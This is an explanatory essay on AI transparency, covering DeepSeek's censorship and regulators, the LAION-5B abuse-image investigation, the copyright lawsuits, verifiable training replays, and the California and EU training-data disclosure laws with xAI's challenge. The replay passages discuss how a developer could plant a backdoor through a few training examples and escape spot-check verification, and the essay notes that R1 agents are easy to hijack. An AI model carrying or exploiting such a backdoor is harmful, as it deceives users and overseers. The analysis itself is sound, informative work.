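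One researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* faults DeepSeek's work for opaque training data, obstacles to reproduction and limited safety tests. Both assessments are fair, because the team revealed far more about its method than about its data.

### Who could make DeepSeek answer

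The Cyberspace Administration of China has real power over DeepSeek. Pan and Xu describe rules that took effect in August 2023 and require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the public. The regulator audits models and can fine companies or shut them down. This meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. But the rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values", and the audits concentrate on how models handle politically sensitive questions. The regulator may therefore hold DeepSeek accountable for censoring too little, while critics abroad object to any censorship.

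Pan and Xu caution that their data cannot prove that regulation caused the censorship, though one comparison suggests it did. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their sample from before the rules took effect, refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the three later Chinese models.

Foreign authorities have had less success. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek's app what personal data they collected. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this wholly insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Australia and Taiwan, among others, barred government bodies from using DeepSeek's service.

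These measures mostly address the risk that the app sends personal data to China. A copy of R1 on a hospital's or bank's own server does not have to send DeepSeek any data, so the privacy risk largely disappears. The censorship and the weakness against hijacking remain, because they are in the weights. By September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the sharing site Hugging Face, and a ban on the app does not stop anyone from using those copies.

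People who use those copies are still better informed than they would be about a closed Chinese model. If R1 had been closed, CAISI could have tested it only through a service its developer controlled, and Naseh and colleagues could not have shown that the censorship persists outside the app. A bank can now learn that R1-0528 agents are easy to hijack, and then choose another model or deny this one access to its email. Rivals benefited too, and Sun thinks R1 may have inspired almost all of 2025's research on reinforcement learning in language models.

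Users can also change what they dislike about the model. Perplexity AI, an American search company, identified about 300 censored subjects, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them and published the result as R1-1776. The retrained model censored none of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues put to it. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission or an explanation of how the censorship arose.

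## LAION-5B and fully open models: what published training data lets outsiders find

DeepSeek published a model and the method behind it but kept the training data private. By contrast, the German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) published LAION-5B, a huge dataset for training image generators, in 2022, so anyone could examine the material that other organisations had used to build their models. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse.

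### What LAION-5B contained

LAION-5B contained about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, each paired with the text that accompanied the picture. LAION (2023) took the links from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, and did not distribute the pictures. Volunteers assembled the dataset for roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*, a newsletter article about the group. One founder, Christoph Schuhmann, was a high school teacher. The founders wanted to give people outside the large technology companies access to training data on the same scale as those companies had. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, on 400 million picture-caption pairs that it kept private.

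Stability AI used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. To train this kind of model, a developer downloads the pictures, adds random noise to them and adjusts the weights until the model can predict the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description.

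Outsiders therefore had both the weights and LAION's index of the pictures that might have shaped them. Stability said it used filters to remove unsafe content before training, but nobody could check that claim against the index, because it didn't list which pictures Stability had kept.

### How a researcher searched 5.85 billion links

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online abuse, told Tech Policy Press that the work began with a tip. Someone outside the observatory thought they had found problematic content in the dataset and could not get anyone to act. Thiel's team started in about September 2023 and published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) three months later. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

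The team searched for abuse images without viewing any, by submitting links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a short numerical fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA can recognise a picture even after someone has resized it. The team also used cryptographic fingerprints, which change completely if one pixel changes and so find only exact copies. Both methods find only images that child-protection organisations have already recorded, so the team also looked for entries that closely resembled confirmed matches and ran software that classifies pictures. It reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

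The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset. The team found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford Internet Observatory finds 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse material* (2023). 404 Media reported that outside experts had validated 1,008 of them. The validated images make up about one in 5.8 million entries in the full dataset, too few for anyone to notice by browsing.

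Thiel could not have obtained this result from Stable Diffusion's weights. The weights file is a few gigabytes, too small to hold billions of pictures, and it contains no links. An investigator might have made the model generate an abuse image, but doing so is a crime in many countries and would have proved little, because an image generator can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. The links also let child-protection organisations locate the images, which no test of the weights could have done. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that work to remove the images was under way when the study came out.

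### The cleaned dataset and the models that stayed as they were

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, on December 19, 2023, the day before the report was published. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day in advance, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers normally warn the organisation concerned before they tell the press, and an earlier warning would have let LAION take the links down sooner.

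The group then spent eight months checking the whole dataset against fingerprints from three sources, the largest of which were the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation.

| Source of the fingerprints | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
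| All three combined | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

The separate counts add up to 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to abuse material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. The second claim goes too far, because LAION matched exact fingerprints and so would have missed resized copies of known images and any image not on the lists. Thiel had found many new candidates that outside parties later verified, so unlisted images did exist.

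On August 30, 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. Besides illegal entries, LAION had removed links to private photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported, and tens of millions of entries that its own safety scores and keyword filters marked as suspicious. People who still had the old dataset could clean it by deleting everything missing from the new one. Because LAION had removed so many harmless entries too, comparing the two versions would not show which entries were illegal.

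LAION did most of what one would want from an accountable organisation, although no regulator had ordered it to. It withdrew the dataset, corrected it, and published the dates and results of each check. But it could only urge other people to delete their copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that a dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the files.

Removing links from the index also did not change the weights of models already trained on the old data, such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel's report recommended ways to alter existing models and advised the websites that host them, but neither Stability nor those websites could apply that advice to copies on private computers.

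### Searching for one's own work

Artists were also searching LAION-5B. The group Spawning AI built a website, Have I Been Trained, where people could enter a keyword or upload a picture to see related entries from the dataset, according to The Decoder.

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists filed the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Andersen relied partly on a search of Have I Been Trained, and Judge William Orrick accepted that the results made her claim plausible enough to proceed. Such evidence is valuable to a plaintiff early in a lawsuit because a judge will not order a company to hand over documents on suspicion alone.

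An entry in the index shows that a picture was available to Stability, but not that it passed the company's filters. It also does not reliably show who owns the rights. In Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, a scholar who searched the dataset found a photograph of Clement Scott, a theatre critic who died in 1904, with text that still described it as copyrighted, although the copyright has almost certainly expired.

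In August 2024 Orrick let the artists pursue two arguments about the models. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, the artists argue that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy because it embodies transformed versions of their works, and that distributing the model therefore distributes the works. Orrick found both arguments plausible but said they depended on whether the models contained the works in some form. He will consider that question at summary judgment, when a judge decides from the evidence whether a trial is needed.

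PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on September 28, 2026, Orrick moved the hearing to September 29, 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. He has set no trial date, but he warned the parties that "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

### Where Stability trained its model

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability in Britain, mainly claiming that Stability had infringed copyright by training on its pictures. British law would apply to that claim only if the training had happened in Britain, which could not be established from either the index or the weights. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped the claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened there. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted work without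 a licence is an infringement, as University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out.

Getty's remaining copyright claim depended on the release of the weights. Getty argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy into Britain because people there could download Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on November 4, 2025 (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025). According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the evidence showed that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. A developer that kept its model on foreign servers would probably not have faced this claim.

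The German court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics took a different view of what a model can contain, but the two rulings need not conflict, since a model may memorise one work and not another. Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. In a US lawsuit, Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs. Judge Trina Thompson refused to dismiss most of that suit in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

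After the British ruling, Getty said in a statement quoted by BusinessCloud that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, and it blamed the lack of transparency rules. Getty has an obvious interest in such rules. Knowing where Stability had trained its model would not have saved Getty's claim, but Getty could then have seen before the trial that the claim was hopeless.

### Scrutiny for those who publish

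Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Fortune (2023) reported OpenAI's statement that it did not use LAION's data and had trained its models to refuse sexual requests involving minors. The Decoder had earlier named OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the models trained on LAION-5B. OpenAI is better placed than The Decoder to know, but outsiders cannot check its answer or search whatever data it used instead.

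Google trained an image generator called Imagen on a LAION dataset, then decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. A company can evidently find problems in its training data without help from the public. But outsiders know about this audit only because Google disclosed it, and they can't tell how often companies skip such audits or keep them private.

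Outsiders continue to find problems in published datasets. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in 2025 that it had found abuse material in another collection used for AI research, and critics had previously found medical patients' photographs in LAION-5B, as The Decoder notes. Private datasets do not necessarily contain less of this material. Companies that scrape the same web will collect much of it too unless their filters are better, and LAION's experience suggests that filters alone are not reliable.

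LAION's openness harmed both LAION and at least one company reported to have used its data. LAION lost its main dataset for eight months and received a lot of bad publicity. But the artists are suing the companies that built and distributed image generators, not LAION. One of those companies, Midjourney, has never released its weights, but it still became a target because critics could search a dataset it had reportedly used. A closed developer is therefore safest when its suppliers also keep their data secret.

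Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review by researchers at ETH Zurich, report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. This is consistent with the decline in the transparency index and with Meta's vaguer reports after Llama 1. It does not show that the LAION affair led other developers to disclose less. OpenAI had kept CLIP's data private before LAION-5B existed, and Meta had stopped naming its sources by July 2023, five months before Thiel's report. Copyright lawsuits are a more likely cause, because the abuse findings mainly gave developers a reason to clean their data.

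LAION became slightly less open. Anyone could download the original dataset, but people who want Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation and agree to conditions. LAION still publishes the data, arguing that outside inspection improves a dataset and that nobody can reproduce research on models such as Llama, whose developers withhold their training data.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Outsiders can answer many questions about the training data of fully open language models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, by searching its text. For example, a novelist can search for a sentence from a book, or a sceptic for the questions from a mathematics test.

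The Allen Institute's tool OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer and looks up its phrases in the training data. OLMo was trained on trillions of tokens, too many to read through for each query, so the institute prepares an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With four trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

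OLMoTrace finds long stretches of OLMo's answers that appear word for word in the training data, sets aside those made up of common words, and shows the user the documents that contain the rest. Someone who gets a false date from the model may find a web page with the same mistake. This gives a critic a specific document to point to, which users of Llama or DeepSeek do not have, but a match does not prove that the page caused the error. The model might have learned it from a paraphrase elsewhere, which an exact search would miss.

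### Replaying a training run

All of this depends on the developer having trained the model on the data it published. A dishonest developer could leave a pirated library out of the published data, or add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Zingg and colleagues stress that users of fully open models cannot normally rule this out. Even someone who could afford to repeat the training would get slightly different weights, and could not tell whether the differences were innocent.

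The differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits of each number, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves enormous numbers of additions, and different chips perform them in different orders. Small discrepancies carry over from each training step to the next.

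In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model whose training anyone can check exactly. Their company, Gensyn, released the model in September 2026. Gensyn's software makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order and round them at the same points. Where chips differ, it makes them all behave like the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes other chips do the same. It also fixes the order of the training text, however many machines share the work.

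Gensyn published the training data, the code and a copy of the weights from every 100th step. A volunteer can replay one step on an ordinary computer, and the result should match the published record bit for bit. No volunteer could replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many people to cover it by checking different steps.

This works only if enough volunteers take part. If they have checked a random half of the steps, a developer who secretly changed ten steps would have about one chance in a thousand of escaping detection, but one who changed a single step would have an even chance. This is a weakness because, as Donaghy and colleagues themselves note, a few pieces of data can be enough to create a backdoor.

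Model size also limits this kind of verification. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights, compared with 70 billion in the Llama model that memorised *Harry Potter*. Zingg and colleagues consider the approach effective for models of about one billion weights but not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. They see drawbacks in the alternatives too, because mathematical proofs of correct training take too much computation and secure chips that certify their own work require users to trust the manufacturer.

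A complete replay would prove that the published data and code produced the published weights, but not that the data was harmless, because the published text could contain a backdoor. If someone found one, the developer could say that an unknown party had planted it on a website and that the company had scraped it by accident.

### What full openness costs the developer

Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software that if enough people read the code, someone will notice every flaw. Zingg and colleagues think this fails for language models because nobody can read the weights like code and the training data is too large to inspect thoroughly.

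Thiel's search shows that size alone does not make a dataset unsearchable. He found about a thousand confirmed images among billions of entries because child-protection organisations already had fingerprints of such images. Copyright owners are in a similar position, since they know what their works look like. Size is a much bigger obstacle to finding a backdoor, because investigators don't know what text to search for.

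Finding a flaw also helps less in a model than in a program, where a programmer can correct the faulty line and send users an update. Zingg and colleagues report that low-compute methods of making a model forget something are unreliable, and that a lasting repair would probably mean training it again. Attackers can use the weights to design better attacks, and knowing the data and training method helps them further. These conclusions come from a review of other people's experiments, and Zingg and colleagues say the conclusions describe current tools and may need revising.

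Developers bear the legal costs of publishing training data, because anyone can search it for copyrighted work or personal details. Developers who plan to publish their data may therefore avoid useful material, and the owners of high-quality private collections rarely agree to publication. Some developers compromise by publishing most of their data, or just links to it. Links are a weaker form of disclosure because the linked material can change or disappear.

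Zingg and colleagues recommend no single level of openness. They suggest that a model with public weights and code but private data may be best for some uses. That might suit a business worried about security, but it would withhold the training data that Thiel and the artists needed.

Few of the developers that accept these drawbacks have much market power. The Allen Institute and EleutherAI are non-profits, Apertus comes from Swiss public institutions, and Gensyn is a start-up with a very small model and its own verification software to promote. They have fewer paying customers to lose, and most exist for research or public service. They are also less tempting to sue than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although publishing the evidence makes them easier to sue. Among large companies, IBM has come closest to this level of disclosure, and only with a small model.

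## Training-data summaries required by California and the European Union

Large companies rarely publish their training data voluntarily, and LAION's experience gives them little reason to do so. California and the European Union now require developers to publish a description of the data, but not the data itself.

### What the two laws require

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, pictures or other content. A developer must post a summary of its training data on its website before offering such a system to Californians, even for free, and again before releasing a substantial update. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022.

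*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the purpose of the data, and the number and kinds of data points. They must disclose whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They must also disclose any cleaning of the data, when they collected it, when they first used it, and whether any of it was synthetic, meaning computer-generated.

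The law requires only a "high-level summary" of all this and does not define "high-level", as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. An earlier version of the bill required "a description", but Shen and colleagues found that legislators weakened this wording after opponents complained about trade secrets and technical feasibility. Lawyers still disagree about whether a developer may write one collective summary for all its datasets. Another firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, thinks a collective summary arguably conflicts with the law, because a bare list of sources wouldn't show who supplied which dataset.

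AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A single penalty would be trivial for a large AI company, so the deterrent effect would depend largely on how a court counted violations. Private parties can also sue under that law, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect the penalties. A novelist whose book a company had copied would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

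In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use a six-page template that the European Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts, in which providers identify themselves and the model, list their data sources, and explain how they respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The list has separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, data from users and synthetic data.

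New models have needed a summary since August 2, 2025, and older ones must have one by August 2, 2027. The European Commission could not fine providers until August 2, 2026, so for the first year a provider that ignored the requirement risked only criticism.

### What the EU waives for open-source models

Article 53 also requires providers to write technical documentation, give instructions to developers who build on the model, and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of most free and open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026).

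Under this waiver, released weights partly substitute for documents. They substitute well for the instructions, because a developer who has the weights and knows the architecture can test the model directly. They are a weaker substitute for technical documentation, which also covers matters such as environmental impact that nobody can work out from the weights. The public loses little directly, since providers keep most of their documentation under the Act confidential anyway, but regulators and developers who build on the model lose more. Both remaining duties concern training data, where weights are a particularly poor substitute for disclosure.

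To qualify for the waiver, a developer must publish the model's architecture and information on how to use it, as well as its weights, and must let others use, modify and distribute the model. Outsiders can't always tell who qualifies. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form.

The waiver also excludes models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the AI Office can add others. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. The same model would exceed the limit at about 24 trillion tokens, and its developer would then have to provide all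 the documents, however freely it shared the weights.

AB 2013 has no general exemption for open-weight models. It does exempt systems used only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, or for national defence.

### What a novelist could find out

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into five levels.

- **Level 1a** describes the data itself, including its size, its types and how the developer processed it.
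- **Level 1b** describes how the developer obtained it, including licences, suppliers and the people who labelled it.
- **Level 2a** gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a particular item is in the data.
- **Level 2b** provides part of the data, such as a set of samples.
- **Level 2c** provides all of it.

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book. She might learn from a level 1a description that the data includes copyrighted books, and from level 1b that the company licensed some of them, but not whether the data includes hers. She might find out if the company names a public collection that she can search, as Meta did with Books3, or releases samples that include her book. Otherwise, she needs a level 2a answer or the whole dataset.

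To learn whether the company used a pirated copy, she would also need a specific level 1b disclosure about where it got the book.

Both laws require only level 1 disclosure. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this mismatch between a law's purpose and the disclosure it requires, and they found no current policy that requires level 2a. Other people's questions need different levels of disclosure.

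| Question | Minimum level | How someone could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data include personal information? | 1a and 1b | A regulator could inspect the data or rely on complaints |
| Did the company pay its data workers fairly? | 1b | Consumers currently can't |
| Is my book in the data? | 2a | Someone would need the data itself to confirm a "no" |
| Are this test's questions in the data? | 2a | The model's behaviour may give some evidence |
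| Does the data represent the people the model will serve? | 2b or 2c | An auditor could analyse a large random sample |

A yes-or-no answer is hard to define because a search for exact strings will miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with small typos. A developer could truthfully report no exact match for a book that it had trained on in altered form. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models wrote out passages word for word although the training data contained none of their exact word sequences. The models had assembled the passages from fragments. A law requiring level 2a would have to define how close a match must be to count, and someone independent would need access to the data to catch false denials. Cooper and colleagues' extraction tests could expose some of these, but mostly for famous books.

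Shen and colleagues warn that answering such queries would be costly and might reveal how a company trains its models. The cost seems manageable, since the Allen Institute already lets people trace phrases through trillions of tokens. The second problem is more serious, because a rival could submit millions of titles and reconstruct much of a company's collection. A law could reduce that risk by limiting answers to people who show they own the work.

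### What developers published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted summaries under California's law. A reader could have guessed nearly all of what OpenAI's summary discloses. It lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It groups the data for OpenAI's various systems together and dates the start of collection to about 2018.

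Google wrote one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to YouTube and Gemini. In it, Google acknowledges that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", and says it uses them under licences or "pursuant to law". Because Google writes only "may", the sentence does not answer the novelist's question.

Anthropic published the most detailed of the three summaries. According to Shen and colleagues, it tried to cover all the required topics and described some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. But they found none of the summaries specific enough to guarantee protection for copyright or personal data, or to change how anyone trains models.

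In January 2026, five months after the EU requirement took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Four smaller developers had published summaries, and Microsoft had posted a similar-looking document for its Phi-4 model without labelling it as a summary.

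The researchers then scored these five documents on 242 checks drawn from the template, such as whether the provider had given a contact. An evaluator scored each check as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave the important ones more weight, and a second person verified the result. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" combines accessibility and ease of understanding.

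| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.90%, A | 97.14%, A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B (SpeakLeash) | 88.02%, B+ | 71.11%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 86.97%, B+ | 94.74%, A |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.50%, B+ | 86.01%, B+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.30%, D | 24.54%, F |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. Where the template covers the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question. The Swiss team behind Apertus filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply.

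Small differences between the scores deserve little weight. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall scores as averages of the section scores, but the published numbers don't match. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, not the published 86%, and Bielik's average about 83%, not 71%. Using these averages would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3, but Microsoft comes last on either calculation.

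A summary can also earn a high grade without telling readers what went into the model. Bielik is a modified version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary. Bria reported using only licensed data, and the template requires relatively little detail about such data, so Bria could score 100% for transparency on most sections without revealing much. The evaluators worked from the published documents, so they could not check the developers' statements against the data.

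Large developers had more reason to comply once fines became possible on August 2, 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for a reaction on Hugging Face in material posted up to September 2, a month later. They searched more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, and found only about 1,500 explicit mentions of the AI Act. Most mentions on the description pages claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, but said little about how anyone had achieved it. The study could not measure compliance, because a developer can publish a summary elsewhere or without naming the Act, and many of the models on the site are too specialised for Article 53 to apply.

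### Why a required summary can stay vague

Shen and colleagues describe two problems besides the specification gap. The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. They compare AI summaries with American nutrition labels, which campaigners often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped these random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food regulators employ many scientists and can test products in a laboratory, whereas officials checking training-data summaries have few AI experts and usually no access to the data.

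Honest disclosure can also cost a developer far more than omission. A developer that names a pirated collection invites copyright suits. Leaving it out risks a $2,500 penalty, and the state probably can't detect the omission. AB 2013 may therefore encourage the same vagueness that Meta adopted after Llama 1. The EU has a clearer enforcer and a standard form, but a Commission official still can't tell from a summary what a provider omitted.

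Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013. At the end of November 2026, however, Popular AI still described enforcement as something that developers "could face".

The "impact gap" remains even if summaries are accurate. Few consumers will read them, and those who do may find no alternative, because most large models are trained on much the same web pages. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After American law required food labels to declare sesame, more manufacturers listed it, since they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for omitting it. Google's statement that its data "may" include copyrighted material works similarly.

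Shen and colleagues conclude that summaries should serve journalists, researchers and non-profits, who could interpret them for everyone else. Those readers would need a common format and one place to find the summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues had to use search engines, chatbots and manual searches to find five summaries.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that information about its datasets is "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

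In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily to find sources their rivals don't use. It says that if it has to describe its sources, rivals can copy them and the trade secret will lose its value. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and American courts can treat trade secrets as property. xAI also argues that consumers care about how well a model performs and would gain little from technical details about datasets.

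Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, replies that a high-level summary probably wouldn't reveal a secret. If xAI had invented an unusually good way of filtering data, for example, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh knows of no case in which a company persuaded a court that a disclosure rule amounted to an outright seizure of its trade secrets. xAI also makes the more conventional claim that the law interferes too heavily with its property. To decide that claim, a court would weigh the economic harm, the law's public purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

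Hattingh notes that disclosure can serve the public, because the dates of the data can show where a model's knowledge is out of date and the sources can help researchers judge the risk that somebody planted harmful text. Hattingh also makes two points in xAI's favour. The law covers systems released before it existed, so a company can't avoid the duty by withdrawing from California now, and disclosure to a regulator might serve some of the same purposes with less harm to the company.

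xAI's free-speech argument is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove a compelling interest and a rule closely tailored to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which the state can require more easily. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports that view in a brief to the appeals court, arguing that accurate product information helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague, because it doesn't specify which datasets a developer must describe or in how much detail.

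Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that information about training data could be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown that its own datasets or methods were special compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On free speech, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted.

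The ruling was a limited win for California. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not that it was likely to prevail, according to MLex (2026). He later paused the case while xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In its opening brief in May, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In September it argued that even a partial account of its sources could give competitors useful information. A group of AI researchers supported California, warning that illegal material and test questions can go unnoticed in undisclosed data (MLex, 2026, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*). The judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November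 28. Developers must still post their summaries while the appeal is pending.

xAI has already posted one. Popular AI describes it as naming broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, much as OpenAI's does. If that satisfies the law, it's hard to see what secret xAI has lost. If California can demand much more, xAI's objection becomes stronger. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

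California defends the law partly by arguing that summaries help people compare systems and trace possible biases, but nobody could usefully compare OpenAI and xAI from lists of such broad categories. More detailed summaries would help the public more, but they would also harm xAI more and make the law easier to attack as a taking of trade secrets.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad free-speech ruling in the case could undermine AI disclosure rules across the country. Hattingh expects California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, to withstand a trade-secret challenge better than AB 2013 because it exempts trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit might uphold only part of AB 2013. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but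 temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### Contents and reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not explain why the developer chose them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find and prioritise pages. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also argues that developers usually document a dataset after making it, and that their accounts make a messy series of decisions look orderly and inevitable.

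More specific duties could partly answer this objection. AB 2013 already requires developers to give some of their reasons, because they must describe the purpose of any cleaning or processing. A stricter law could require a developer to publish the rules its crawler follows, the thresholds its filters use and the share of text they remove from each language. A critic could then argue that a filter discards too much Polish or Swahili, and propose another. An auditor with access to the code could check whether the developer had described the filter correctly.

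Motives are much harder to regulate. If a law had required Meta to explain why it trained on books, Meta could have truthfully written that such text improves a model, and left out the failed licensing talks that later emerged in court. Requiring companies to record such decisions when staff make them, and to show those records to a regulator on request, would come closer to what Orr wants than a longer public summary.

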